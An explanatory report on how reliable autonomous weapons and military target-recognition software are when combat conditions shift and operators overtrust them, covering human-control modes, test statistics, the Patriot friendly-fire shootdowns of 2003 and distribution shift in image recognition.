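# Reliability of autonomous military systems when combat conditions change and operators trust them too much

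## What are autonomous military systems, and what does it mean to call one reliable?

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. The definition includes radar-directed guns that shoot down missiles in the last seconds before they reach a ship, missiles that home in on enemy radar emissions, and a growing number of drones. Decision-support software is related, but it only recommends or ranks targets and leaves the decision to a person. Militaries judge all of these systems by their record in trials and earlier fighting, and they usually keep a person in place to catch mistakes. But the next battle may differ from everything in that record, and the person may have stopped checking because the system has nearly always been right.

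Robert Work's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021) traces American autonomous weapons back to the Mk-24 "Fido", a torpedo that steered toward the sound of German submarines and first saw combat in May 1943. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), lists 154 military systems in service or development with some automated targeting. Of these, 49 could attack without a person's direct involvement and 50 only advised an operator. Few of the systems used artificial intelligence in the current sense. DiNapoli's *The End of the Loop* (2026) describes autonomy as a capability and AI as something that enables it, but a few fixed rules can enable it too.

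### One engagement, step by step

An attack is a sequence of steps, which militaries call "detect-to-engage" or the kill chain. Suppose a missile is flying toward a warship. The ship's radar picks up a reflection (detect) and joins successive reflections into a path with a speed and heading (track). A person or a machine then determines what kind of object it is (classify) and whose it is (identify), chooses whether to attack it (decide), and launches a weapon (fire). It may still be possible to call off the attack before the weapon hits (abort).

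The Phalanx, an American close-in gun, can do nearly all of this alone. Its software checks whether an object is getting closer, whether its path would hit the ship and how fast it is moving. It treats anything on a collision course within a set range of speeds as a target, and the crew can adjust the limits. It does not check nationality. Larger missile-defence systems often add identification friend or foe (IFF), equipment that queries an aircraft's transponder, and their crews load the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft. But IFF can only confirm a friend, as SIPRI points out. An aircraft that doesn't reply may be an enemy or an ally with a broken transponder. These systems act quickly. The British Rapier, for example, needs six seconds from detection to launch.

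A loitering munition is a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target to dive on. Operators of the Israeli Harpy, which was built to destroy air-defence radars, choose the type of target and the area before launch. The Harpy then flies there, searches for radar signals and dives on the source without anyone looking at that particular radar first. A later model, the Harop, also has a mode in which an operator watches through its sensors and can call off the attack until a few seconds before impact.

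With terminal guidance, a drone steers itself only for the last stretch of its flight, typically after the pilot has found the target on a video feed and locked the software onto it. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 study that draws on dozens of interviews, put the usual lock-on range in combat at about a kilometre and found that people still made the engagement decisions. Software is taking over more of the process. Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, a Ukrainian investigation of November 2026, describes Russian drones and missiles that lock on automatically and keep guiding themselves after they lose contact with the operator. It also cites Ukrainian intelligence reports of weapons that search for and choose their own targets, which is a larger step with thinner public evidence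 behind it.

A target-recommendation system suggests targets but does not fire weapons. Project Maven, the US military's programme for running image recognition on drone video, flags objects of interest, and people decide what to do about them. In an April 2026 paper, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) calls this a non-lethal application with lethal implications. That seems fair, since a wrong label can be passed on to a weapon crew that never saw the footage.

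| Step | Air-defence system | Loitering munition (Harpy) | Drone with terminal guidance | Target-recommendation system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Machine | Machine | Pilot, sometimes with software | Machine |
| Track | Machine | Machine | Machine, after lock-on | Machine or analyst |
| Classify | Machine, by speed and path | Machine, by radar signal | Pilot, sometimes with software | Machine |
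| Identify | Machine and operator, with IFF where fitted | No separate check | Pilot | Person |
| Decide | Operator or machine, depending on mode | Person, before launch | Pilot | Person |
| Fire | Machine, on approval or by itself | Machine | Machine flies the final approach | A separate weapon |
| Abort | Operator, if time allows | Nobody | Pilot, while the link lasts | Person, by rejecting the recommendation |

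### What happens if the operator does nothing

The usual labels for human control differ in what happens when the operator does nothing. A system with a human in the loop waits for approval before firing, so it holds fire if the operator is too distracted or confused to respond. A system with a human on the loop fires unless a person stops it, so the same lapse lets the shot go ahead. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) adds a third case, out of the loop, in which nobody can watch and intervene in time.

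Scharre measures the danger by the time between when a system starts to go wrong and when a person can correct it. An operator in the loop can correct it before the first wrong shot. An operator on the loop has to notice the fault, understand it and act, and the weapon may keep firing meanwhile. With the operator out of the loop, the weapon in the worst case keeps firing until it runs out of ammunition.

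The labels describe how a machine is used more than the machine itself. The South Korean company DODAAM designed its Super aEgis II sentry gun to run the whole sequence by itself. Prospective buyers worried about mistakes, so the company added in-the-loop and on-the-loop modes. According to the company, every customer at the time of SIPRI's survey had chosen the in-the-loop mode. Many air-defence systems, including Patriot, can also switch between modes.

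A label can also overstate what the person can do. Active protection systems, which shoot down rockets aimed at a tank, react far too fast for anyone to veto a particular shot, although the crew can turn the whole system off. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* argues that the ability of an AI system's users to exercise appropriate judgement matters as much as whether the system is free of bias.

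### Written rules and learned patterns

In rule-based automation, an engineer writes the test. Examples include the Phalanx checks and older target-recognition software, which compares a sensor reading with a library of stored signatures and reports whether they match. Such software fails when something other than the intended target satisfies the rule. In *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, the philosopher Nathan Wood (2026) gives the example of anti-tank weapons that search for certain sounds or ground vibrations and may therefore attack heavy construction or farm machinery.

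In machine learning, a model learns a rule from labelled examples instead of having engineers write it. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels. The resulting rule is spread over those numbers, and often no one can state it. A model trained on images returns an answer for any image, including one unlike all its examples, and that answer can look just as confident as one for a familiar image. ARI reports that Maven's early training images came from the war in Afghanistan, and that the software was of little use over Ukraine in 2022 until the model was trained on satellite images of Ukraine. A gap between the conditions a system was built and tested for and the conditions in which it is used is called distribution shift.

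Both rule-based and learned software can be brittle, which means that they work well on expected cases and fail sharply on unusual ones. Scharre observes that a complex system has too many possible interactions, among its parts and with its surroundings, for anyone to check, and this holds for written code as well. After an accident, investigators can usually find the faulty rule in a rule-based system, but they may find nothing so definite in a learned one. ARI draws this contrast somewhat too sharply when it says that engineers can trace the failures of older systems afterwards, while learned systems degrade unpredictably and without warning. The difference matters more every year because machine learning is moving onto the battlefield. SIPRI could still describe its use for target recognition as experimental in 2017; by 2025, CSIS found, Ukrainian firms were training small models to run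 on cheap chips aboard drones.

### Reliable at what, where and in whose hands

Reliability is the probability that a system does its task correctly under stated conditions for a stated time or number of uses. The number means little without those conditions. Wood (2024), in *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, illustrates this with a simple measure of a rifle's reliability, how often it jams. A rifle will jam less in a laboratory than in the field, less in a temperate forest than in a swamp, and less in a swamp than in a sandy desert. It will also jam less for a trained marine who keeps clearing out the sand than for a novice.

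The same arithmetic applies to a targeting system. In an invented example, a recogniser is right 99% of the time against open ground and 70% of the time against cluttered ground. If 95% of the test cases are open ground, it scores 0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.70, or about 97.6%. That score is correct for the mix of cases in the test, but the same recogniser scores 84.5% at a front where half the cases are cluttered.

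Three other words often stand in for reliability and mean different things.

Accuracy, for a weapon, is how close it lands to the point it was aimed at. The standard measure is circular error probable, the radius of a circle around the target within which half the shots fall. For American bombs dropped on Germany in the Second World War it was 3,300 feet, according to Work, while guided weapons now miss by tens of feet or less on average. A missile can be that accurate and hit an airliner. (For recognition software the word means the share of correct labels, which is closer to reliability and just as dependent on the test cases.)

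Safety concerns unintended harm, and a reliable weapon can still be unsafe. Anti-radiation missiles generally lock onto the strongest radio source in view and cannot tell a military radar from a civilian one. If fired into an area that contains both, such a missile may work as designed and kill civilians. Wood calls this predictable misbehaviour and blames the user who fired it there. A weapon can also be safe but unreliable, for example if it never goes off.

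A system is effective if using it achieves the military purpose. CSIS reports that autonomous navigation raised the share of Ukrainian drone strikes that reached their targets from around 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent, even though crews expected a hit within a "reasonable radius" rather than on a chosen point. Those drones were more effective without being especially accurate. The figures come from a study based on interviews with officials and manufacturers, and they cover one period of one war.

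### Missed threats and wrong engagements

An air-defence system can fail to fire at a real missile (a missed threat) or fire at something it should have left alone (a wrong engagement). A single reliability score can hide which error the system is prone to.

Missed threats and wrong engagements are linked because friendly and enemy targets can look alike to the sensors. Most attacking missiles fly faster and descend more steeply than most aircraft, but some aircraft dive and some missiles are slow, so whoever sets the system's engagement limits must draw them somewhere in this overlap. Widening the limits catches more missiles but also more aircraft. The form of human control also affects which error is more likely. An operator's lapse tends to cause a missed threat when the operator is in the loop and a wrong engagement when the operator is on the loop.

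How much harm each error does depends on the mix of friendly aircraft and enemy missiles in the sky. Over Iraq in 2003, friendly aircraft sorties outnumbered enemy missile attacks by about 4,000 to one, according to a Pentagon advisory panel cited in Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*. At that ratio, a system that mistook one friendly flight in a thousand for a missile would raise about four false alarms for every real attack.

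Better information can reduce both errors at once, but gathering it usually takes time. The analyst Larry Lewis, whom Brookings cites, recommends "tactical patience", which means holding fire or moving closer until the identification is firmer. This suits uncrewed machines, because waiting too long may mean losing only the machine. It is much less attractive for a ship's crew with seconds left.

### Judging the machine or judging its use

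Much of the public argument about autonomous weapons concerns the machine alone. Human Rights Watch has written that such weapons would face "great, if not insurmountable, difficulties" in telling lawful from unlawful targets, and the roboticist Noel Sharkey argued in 2010 that no artificial intelligence system had the properties needed to make that distinction. The sentry guns in SIPRI's survey, for example, could recognise a human being but could not distinguish a soldier from a civilian.

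Wood argues that a system should be assessed together with its users, its crew and its setting, and that the test is whether this combination is "predictable enough for a particular mission". The laws of war mainly restrict attacks, he says, and a bomb is lawful if people use it properly, even though it cannot distinguish between targets. He imagines an enemy headquarters with five to ten civilians inside. The attacker can bomb it and kill everyone, or send in an armed drone that recognises uniforms well but sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle, and will probably shoot three to five of the civilians. Wood thinks the drone is the better choice despite its errors and, other things equal, the legally required one.

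Wood seems clearly right about reliability, since the definition already requires stated conditions. But in his example, the commander already has the estimate of three to five. Making that estimate requires knowing how the drone errs in similar buildings, with people dressed and equipped like these. The estimate has no basis if the enemy has changed uniforms or the building is full of smoke. Wood's conclusion does depend on combatants being able to make "reasonable and defensible assessments" of what will follow. He also sets aside the argument by Alexander Blanchard and Mariarosaria Taddeo that autonomous weapons are inherently unpredictable, because they define such weapons more narrowly, as systems that can learn or otherwise adapt. This leaves open the harder case of a learned system used in a new place by people who don't know its limits.

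### When both safeguards fail together

A military that sends a system into such a place relies on the operator to make up for what cannot be known from the record. ARI's most useful observation is that human oversight is weakest in the same conditions that make autonomy worth having (speed, volume, broken communications). ARI is campaigning for a legal minimum on decision time, and its claim that on-the-loop supervision "collapses" in combat is stronger than a few accidents can establish. Still, it is easy to see how supervision could weaken. In a mass raid, operators face unfamiliar tracks and have only seconds to judge each one. Jamming makes autonomous guidance attractive because, as RSIS (2026) notes of Ukrainian drones, a weapon that needs no link to its operator gives the jammer nothing to attack, but the operator may also have no way to call the weapon back. A long run of correct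 answers in easy conditions can also produce overtrust, which is more trust than the system's reliability in the present conditions warrants.

The chance that a wrong engagement goes through is the chance that the machine is wrong multiplied by the chance that the operator misses the error. To use invented figures again, if the machine errs in 1% of cases in familiar conditions and the operator misses 10% of those errors, a wrong engagement goes through in 0.1% of cases. If conditions change so that the machine errs in 15% of cases and the hurried, trusting operator misses 60% of the errors, the rate rises to 9%, which is 90 times higher. A planner who allowed for the machine's higher error rate but assumed the operator would still miss only 10% of errors would have expected 1.5%.

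## How much does a good record prove?

The planner in that example already knew how often the machine erred, but a real planner has to estimate its error rate from trials and past engagements. Even if the next battle resembles the earlier ones in every way that matters, a short run of successes supports a much weaker claim about its reliability than most people would guess.

### What a clean run rules out

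Take a system that fails with probability p each time someone uses it, and assume that the uses are independent, so that one outcome gives no information about the next. The chance of seeing no failures in n uses is (1 − p)^n. If p is large, a long clean run would be a remarkable piece of luck, and the usual convention is to rule out any p that would produce such a run less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the highest failure rate that the record leaves open:

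p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n this is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

At 95% confidence, ten successes in ten trials are consistent with a failure rate as high as 26%, and a hundred in a hundred with a rate as high as 3%. To support a claim of 99% reliability, a tester needs 299 trials without a failure. A claim of 99.9% takes 2,995, and each additional nine takes about ten times as many. If one trial fails, the 99% claim requires 473 trials in total.

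According to *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019), the 95% means that if the true failure rate were above the bound, the chance of a clean record would be at most 5%. It is easy to mistake this for a 95% probability that the system is good. If a military put 100 designs through the 299-trial test, and each had a true failure rate of 1%, about five would finish without a failure.

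Militaries often accept less than 95% confidence. STAT T&E COE (2013), an American defence centre for test statistics, describes a "three times rule", under which testers run a system for three times its required average time between failures and allow at most one failure. A drone that has to average 100 hours between failures would fly for 300 hours. The rule gives 80% confidence, so a drone that falls just short of the requirement still passes about one time in five.

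### Two shootdowns and four failure rates

The Defense Science Board (2005), the Pentagon advisory panel that produced the 4,000-to-one ratio Brookings cited, reviewed the Patriot air-defence system's performance in Iraq in 2003. Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The panel scored eight as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and called the missile defence "a substantial success". That description is fair, but the record is weak evidence about the next war, because even nine successes in nine engagements are consistent with a true failure rate of 28%.

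Patriots also shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people. Hawley, an Army psychologist who studied how the service handled the human side of the system, divides these two incidents by the 11 engagements that US units fought and gets a rate of 18% (*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, 2007). The exact 95% interval around that figure runs from about 2% to 52%, so 11 engagements are too few to tell whether Patriot hits a friendly aircraft in one engagement out of 50 or one out of two.

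Even the figure of 11 needs some care. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, calls all 11 "ballistic missile engagements", but the Patriot had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile. *PATRIOT = H.A.L.?* (2004), an article about a "60 Minutes" broadcast, reports that Patriots attacked friendly targets in three of 12 uses, or 25%. The Defense Science Board also lists three friendly-fire incidents, but in one of them an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery. The higher figure seems to count that incident as an attack by a Patriot.

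The choice of denominator matters far more than these details. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so two shootdowns come to one in 20,500 flights. The panel points out that with some 60 Patriot fire units deployed, the possible observations of friendly aircraft were "in the millions". If every unit had seen every flight once, there would have been 2.46 million observations (41,000 × 60). That is an upper limit, because many flights never came near a Patriot.

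| Two shootdowns divided by | Rate | Question answered |
|---|---|---|
| 11 engagements by US units | 18% | When a Patriot fires, how likely is the target to be friendly? |
| 1,800 unit-days (60 units for 30 days) | 0.11% | How often should a commander expect a deployed unit to shoot down a friend? |
| 41,000 coalition sorties | 0.005% | How likely is an average flight to end this way? |
| Up to 2.46 million radar observations | 0.00008% or more | How often does seeing a friendly aircraft lead to shooting it down? |

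All four rates describe the same two events. The 18% is the right figure for an officer who has just heard that a battery fired and wants to know what it hit, but it depends on how many missiles Iraq launched. If Iraq had launched 90 and the Patriots had stopped them all, the same two shootdowns would have given a rate of about 2%, even though the system would have been no better at recognising friendly aircraft. The rate per sortie suits someone planning an air campaign, though pilots who crossed a Patriot's field of fire ran a higher risk than the average. An engineer working on the classification software needs the rate per observation, which must be extremely low because the system has so many chances to make a mistake.

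### Failures too rare to test for

If a military would accept one friendly shootdown in every ten campaigns like that of 2003, each with 2.46 million observations, the system could make the fatal error at most about once in 25 million observations. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating this takes about 74 million observations without a shootdown, or 30 clean campaigns.

Civil aviation faced the same problem earlier. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a typical requirement for flight-control computers, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. Such a computer would fail on average once in about ten billion hours, so testing a single copy until it failed would take more than a million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years and would produce only one failure, which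 is a poor basis for estimating the failure rate.

The testing time required depends heavily on how often the system has to respond to something new. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system received one input a month, and engineers could run each test in a tenth of a second, the million years of testing would shrink to 16 days. This helps little in air defence, where software must continually judge many tracks at once. Someone also has to check whether the answer in every test was correct.

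Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reach a similar conclusion with a different argument in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. They imagine an observer who starts with no opinion about a system's failure rate and then watches it run for t₀ hours without a failure. For this observer, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t). So a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of failing within the next 1,000, and the observer would have to watch it run for a billion hours without failing to have even odds that it will last another billion.

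The lowest failure probability that anyone can demonstrate depends on the system and on how much evidence people can collect. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) make this point in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* because readers sometimes took this work to set a fixed limit, such as one in 10,000. Cheap computing has moved the limit by letting engineers run enormous numbers of simulated tests, but they must then establish that the simulation is faithful and that the program checking the results is correct. For a weapon, the simulation must also include a believable enemy. Ashmore (2014), writing from Britain's defence laboratory in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, adds that quantification is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not practical in every case. He warns that where it is possible, developers who merely follow a standard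 may miss chances to reduce risk.

Testing is still useful for weapons. A commander might be content with an interceptor that works 95% of the time, and 59 trials without a failure support that claim. But trials alone cannot rule out rare and catastrophic errors.

### What earlier evidence can add

Testers usually begin a trial with knowledge from design reviews, component tests and similar systems. Bayesian methods express this knowledge as a prior, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, and update it with the trial results. The *Reliability Test Planning Guidance* from DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, compares two test plans that each allow one failure and carry a 10% risk of accepting a bad system. The classical plan requires 7,780 miles of driving and would reject a good system 58% of the time, while the Bayesian plan requires 2,940 miles and would reject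 a good system 5% of the time.

When a system has had too little testing, conclusions about its reliability can depend mostly on the prior, the assessor's belief before the tests, so that belief needs to be right. Littlewood and Strigini ask what an assessor must believe beforehand to conclude, after 1,000 hours without failure, that a system has an even chance of lasting a million. In one of their examples the assessor must start by giving it a 46% chance, and in another 49.9%, so the 1,000 hours barely change the estimate.

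Hardly anyone can justify a complete distribution, either. Conservative Bayesian inference, which *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) applies to self-driving cars, requires only one defensible statement from the assessor, such as being 80% confident that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. Of all the distributions that fit this statement, the method uses the one that gives the most pessimistic answer. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) concludes that this could reduce the road testing of a self-driving car to a feasible amount if the assessor already has fairly high confidence in the car. It is doubtful that an assessor would have that much confidence in a new weapon.

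The most practical Bayesian reply is to limit each prediction to what the record so far can support. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) considers a new airliner with perhaps 1,000 test flights behind it. Those flights cannot support a prediction about the type's whole working life, but they may support one about a few aircraft over their first six months. If those months pass without a failure, they support a prediction for a larger fleet over the next six. A military could field a weapon this gradually in peacetime, but in a war it is more likely to deploy everything it has at once. The airliner argument also requires a reasonable chance that the software contains no faults at all, and an image recogniser with a known error rate cannot meet that condition.

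### Why wartime records are worth less

So far each trial has counted as separate evidence, but combat engagements come in clusters. A battery might fire 30 times in one night at the same type of missile, from the same direction and in the same weather. If intercept attempts in the same raid tend to succeed or fail together, 300 clean intercepts in ten raids are closer to ten trials than to 300, and the highest failure rate consistent with that record is closer to 26% than to 1%.

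Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, show how little a clean record can prove when test outcomes depend on one another. If the first outcome determines all the later ones, a system with a 10% failure rate has a 90% chance of a spotless record, however long the testing goes on. They then take an assessor who thinks the trials are probably independent but allows a 5% chance that successes cluster. In the worst case consistent with those beliefs, the assessor's confidence rises with the number of clean trials, reaches a peak and then falls towards zero. This can happen because a very long clean run can be better evidence that the tests were too easy, or that the scoring missed failures, than that the system is superb. The assessor can avoid this result by ruling out those explanations, but more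 trials of the same kind will not rule them out.

An enemy can also influence the conditions a weapon faces next. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) estimates how much a record still counts when conditions change. In its example, a self-driving car has driven through a city's winter and now faces its summer, and 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios count for as much as about 120 summer ones. Even this reduced figure assumes that the assessor is 90% sure summer is no more dangerous than winter, a belief based on a fall in the share of difficult scenarios from 14% to 9%. The seasons change regardless of the car's record, but an enemy who has watched a weapon succeed will look for the attack it handles worst. A military would therefore struggle to justify the same 90% confidence, and without some such confidence the old record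 counts for little or nothing.

The Patriot's nine successes show how narrow a record can be. All nine were against ballistic missiles. *Patriots Hold Your Applause* (2003) reports analyst Victoria Samson's view that the Iraqi missiles of 2003 were slower and easier to hit than the Scuds of 1991, and that Patriots could not handle Iraq's low-flying cruise missiles. The Defense Science Board partly agreed that the ballistic missiles were easy targets, but thought that their short range and the need to intercept them at high altitude made them "somewhat stressing".

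A count of engagements leaves out the system's errors when nobody fires, although these errors are the best available warning of a shootdown. Robert Riggs, a reporter who accompanied a Patriot battery in 2003, described operators seeing incoming missiles that did not exist and friendly aircraft that the system had labelled as missiles. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of similar "close calls" in 1991. No shootdown followed, and in his account the Army came home complacent and trusted the automatic mode too much. Successes can also be miscounted. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*, congressional and independent analyses after the 1991 war concluded that Patriots might have missed every Scud they targeted.

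A log that records failures without their type can lead assessors to underestimate how much evidence they need after a failure. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines how many further successes would restore 95% confidence in safety software that earned it through a long failure-free run and then failed once. An assessor who separates false alarms from missed dangers may need about a thousand times as many as one who counts all failures together. Under weaker starting assumptions, no number is enough. The difference appears only after a failure, so a coarse log looks adequate until then. For a weapon, the log would at least have to separate missed threats from wrong engagements.

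### When the system keeps changing

Strictly, a system's record starts again from zero with every software update. Discarding the earlier record seems wasteful, though, because most updates are made to remove a known fault. Analysts can use that record in reliability-growth models, which estimate the latest version's reliability by fitting a curve to the improvement in the intervals between successive failures. The models assume that engineers repair each fault as it appears.

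For modest targets this works quite well. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993 that such models could often give accurate predictions, and that engineers could tell which predictions to trust by checking earlier ones against what happened. The models also show when further testing adds little reliability. In data they give for a command-and-control system, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, from 6,380 units to 74,364, while the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold, from 289 units to 1,054. Progress slows because frequent faults show up early and the remaining ones almost never appear. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

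Growth models do not make it practical to show that a system fails very rarely. Butler and Finelli fitted one to a program whose failure rate per input had fallen from 98% after the first repair to under 0.08% after the sixth. The fitted curve implied that meeting the one-in-a-billion requirement would mean removing 23 faults, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

The models also depend on good repairs. Most of them treat every fix as perfect or average out the setbacks, but a bad fix can introduce a fault worse than the one it removed, and the only direct way to rule this out is another long run without failures. Retraining a learned model makes this harder, because it can change the system's behaviour in cases nobody meant to affect. Littlewood and Strigini also noted that, as of 1993, engineers could not use the models to convert a failure rate seen in testing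 into one for a different setting, because they had no way to measure how demanding a program's surroundings were.

A growth curve fitted to software faults does not account for crew training. After 2003 the Army developed a new version of the Patriot's software, Post-Deployment Build 6, to correct many of the deficiencies that the war had exposed. Hawley reports that in the version's 2006 operational test, simulated friendly shootdowns and the conditions that lead to them were still "all-too-frequent". Part of the trouble was that the crews' training had not kept up with the system.

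## Why does performance change when combat conditions change?

A weapon's software can start to fail in a new place even though nothing has broken and nobody has changed the code. Software that identifies objects relies on patterns linking them to sensor readings, such as the speed at which missiles usually fly or how a tank looks from above. Only some of these patterns hold outside the place and season in which the training data was collected.

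### Three kinds of change

Let x be an input, such as a radar image, and y its correct label, such as "tank" or "truck". A set of conditions can be described by a probability distribution P(x, y), which gives how often each combination of input and label occurs. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) gives the usual definition of distribution shift, which is a difference between P(x, y) in use and the P(x, y) from which the training data were drawn.

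New terrain, a new season or a new sensor causes covariate shift, in which P(x), the distribution of inputs, changes but P(y | x), the probability of each label given the input, stays the same. A tank covered in snow should still be labeled a tank, but the training images may include nothing like it. Maven had this problem over Ukraine. ARI gives a civilian parallel in which a model trained on overhead images of Houston would perform poorly over Russia or Germany.

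The frequency of each class, P(y), can change while the members of each class look the same as before. According to Brookings, American Patriot units went to Iraq in 2003 expecting heavy missile attacks but mostly saw friendly aircraft during the war.

The meaning of an input can also change, which alters P(y | x). A pickup truck that carried vegetables last month may carry a machine gun under a tarpaulin today and look the same from the air. Tian (2024) calls this posterior drift in the university slides *Lecture 2*. Small Wars Journal's *Algorithmic Fratricide* (2025) describes a hypothetical coalition force that operates Soviet-designed T-72 tanks. A model trained only on enemy T-72s would label them hostile with high confidence. A sharper camera would not help, because the image does not show which side the crew is on.

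Combat conditions usually change in several ways at once. When a front moves from farmland into a city, buildings and shadows alter the images the system receives, civilians start to outnumber soldiers, and a long object in someone's hands is less likely to be a rifle.

### The same detector with fewer targets

Suppose a detector catches 95% of targets and wrongly flags 2% of everything else. In the table below, those two rates stay fixed and only the share of objects that are targets changes.

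| Targets among 10,000 objects | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 (half) | 4,750 | 100 | 98% |
| 100 (one in a hundred) | 95 | 198 | 32% |
| 2 (about the ratio of missiles to friendly flights over Iraq in 2003) | 2 | 200 | 1% |

Suppose a detector raises an alarm for 95% of targets and 2% of other objects. An alarm then multiplies the odds that an object is a target by 0.95/0.02, or 47.5. When half the objects are targets, the odds after an alarm are 47.5 to 1. When only 1 in 100 is a target, they are roughly 1 to 2, so most alarms are false.

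Overall accuracy does not show this. The detector labels 96.5% of objects correctly when half are targets and 98.0% when one in a hundred is a target. The figure rises because the detector is slightly better at dismissing non-targets than at catching targets. An office that tracked only the share of correct labels would record an improvement. An operator who learned to trust the alarms when half the objects were targets would also see nothing unusual, because the detector still responds to each object the same way.

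This is the easiest kind of shift to correct for, because anyone who knows the new mix can redo the arithmetic before the battle. Acting on the result is harder, because to make 98% of alarms correct again when one object in a hundred is a target, engineers would have to cut the false-flag rate from 2% to about 0.02% without missing more targets. A stricter threshold alone will normally miss more of them. The mix also depends partly on what the enemy launches, which the Patriot units' planners guessed wrongly.

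### What theory can guarantee

For changes in the inputs and their meaning, no such simple correction exists, but there is a theorem that limits the damage. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved that for a model making yes-or-no judgements,

error in new conditions ≤ error in old conditions + ½d + λ

The error in old conditions is what an ordinary test measures.

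The distance d measures how much the old and new inputs differ, relative to the family of models in use. For any two models in that family, the rate at which they disagree with each other may differ between old and new inputs, and d is twice the largest such difference for any pair. If two models agree on almost all the old inputs but often disagree on the new ones, engineers could not have used the old data to tell which model to trust. They can approximate such a distance by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. The better the classifier does this, the greater the distance.

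The joint error λ is the lowest sum of error in old conditions and error in new conditions that any single model in the family could achieve. It is large when the same inputs mean different things in old and new conditions. If a certain type of truck makes up a tenth of all objects in both conditions, but is always civilian in the old ones and always armed in the new ones, every model will be wrong about it in one or the other, so λ is at least 10%.

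With invented figures of 3% for the old error, 30% for half the distance and 5% for λ, the bound is 38%, so the true error could be anywhere from zero to 38%.

A military usually cannot calculate even that before a battle. Estimating d requires inputs from the new conditions, though they need no labels. Drone footage of the terrain would therefore help, but it will not show camouflage that the enemy has yet to put up. Calculating λ requires correct labels from the new conditions, and anyone who had enough of those could test the system on them directly. Ben-David and colleagues expected differences in labelling to be small in practice. That assumption is reasonable for their example of a spam filter that moves from one user to another, because people mostly agree about what spam is, but it is a poor one when an opponent gains by making a weapon look like a farm truck.

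The estimate of d also needs a margin for sampling error. With m unlabelled inputs from each setting, the theorem adds

4√((2V ln(2m) + ln(2/δ))/m)

where δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails and V, the VC dimension, measures how flexible the family of models is. Large neural networks are very flexible. If V is one million, it takes about 670 million inputs from each setting to bring this margin below 1, which is an error of 100%. Breitholtz and Johansson (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, evaluated existing bounds on image-classification tasks and found all of them vacuous, meaning too loose to rule anything out. They tightened the guarantees greatly with newer mathematics, but most bounds in the literature still had the problem of being vacuous or containing terms that nobody can estimate. The theorem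 is more useful as a list of what a planner would have to know than as a source of figures.

### How far accuracy falls

In December 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence official, described a test of an experimental target-recognition program. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, testers first gave the program readings from a sensor searching at an angle for a single surface-to-surface missile. They then gave it readings from a second sensor searching for several missiles from almost directly above, and it was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" on the new data.

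The 90% was the program's confidence in its own answers, not its earlier accuracy. Simpson indicated that the program had performed well on the original view but gave no accuracy figure for it, so the size of the drop to 25% is unknown. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles also changed together, so the account does not show which of these changes reduced accuracy. This is one general's spoken summary of a single test, though the result fits what researchers have since measured in more controlled conditions.

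The largest of these drops comes from synthetic aperture radar, which builds an image of the ground from echoes collected along an aircraft's path and works at night and through cloud. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, trained a neural network to tell apart 40 types of civilian vehicle on sandstone and bare soil, then tested it at a factory, in a built-up area and in woodland. Its accuracy was 96.8% on held-out images from the familiar scenes and 22.8% in the new ones, compared with 2.5% for random guessing.

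Performance fell partly because the network had learned to recognise the ground. When Shaya blanked out the vehicles and trained a network on the remaining background, the network still named the vehicle correctly 75.6% of the time in familiar scenes, but only 6.9% in new ones. The same shortcut exists in MSTAR, a set of radar images of ten military vehicles that researchers have used as a benchmark for more than 25 years. Networks score about 99% on MSTAR, and Shaya's network still scored 73.3% with the vehicle removed and only a thin frame of ground left around the edge of each image.

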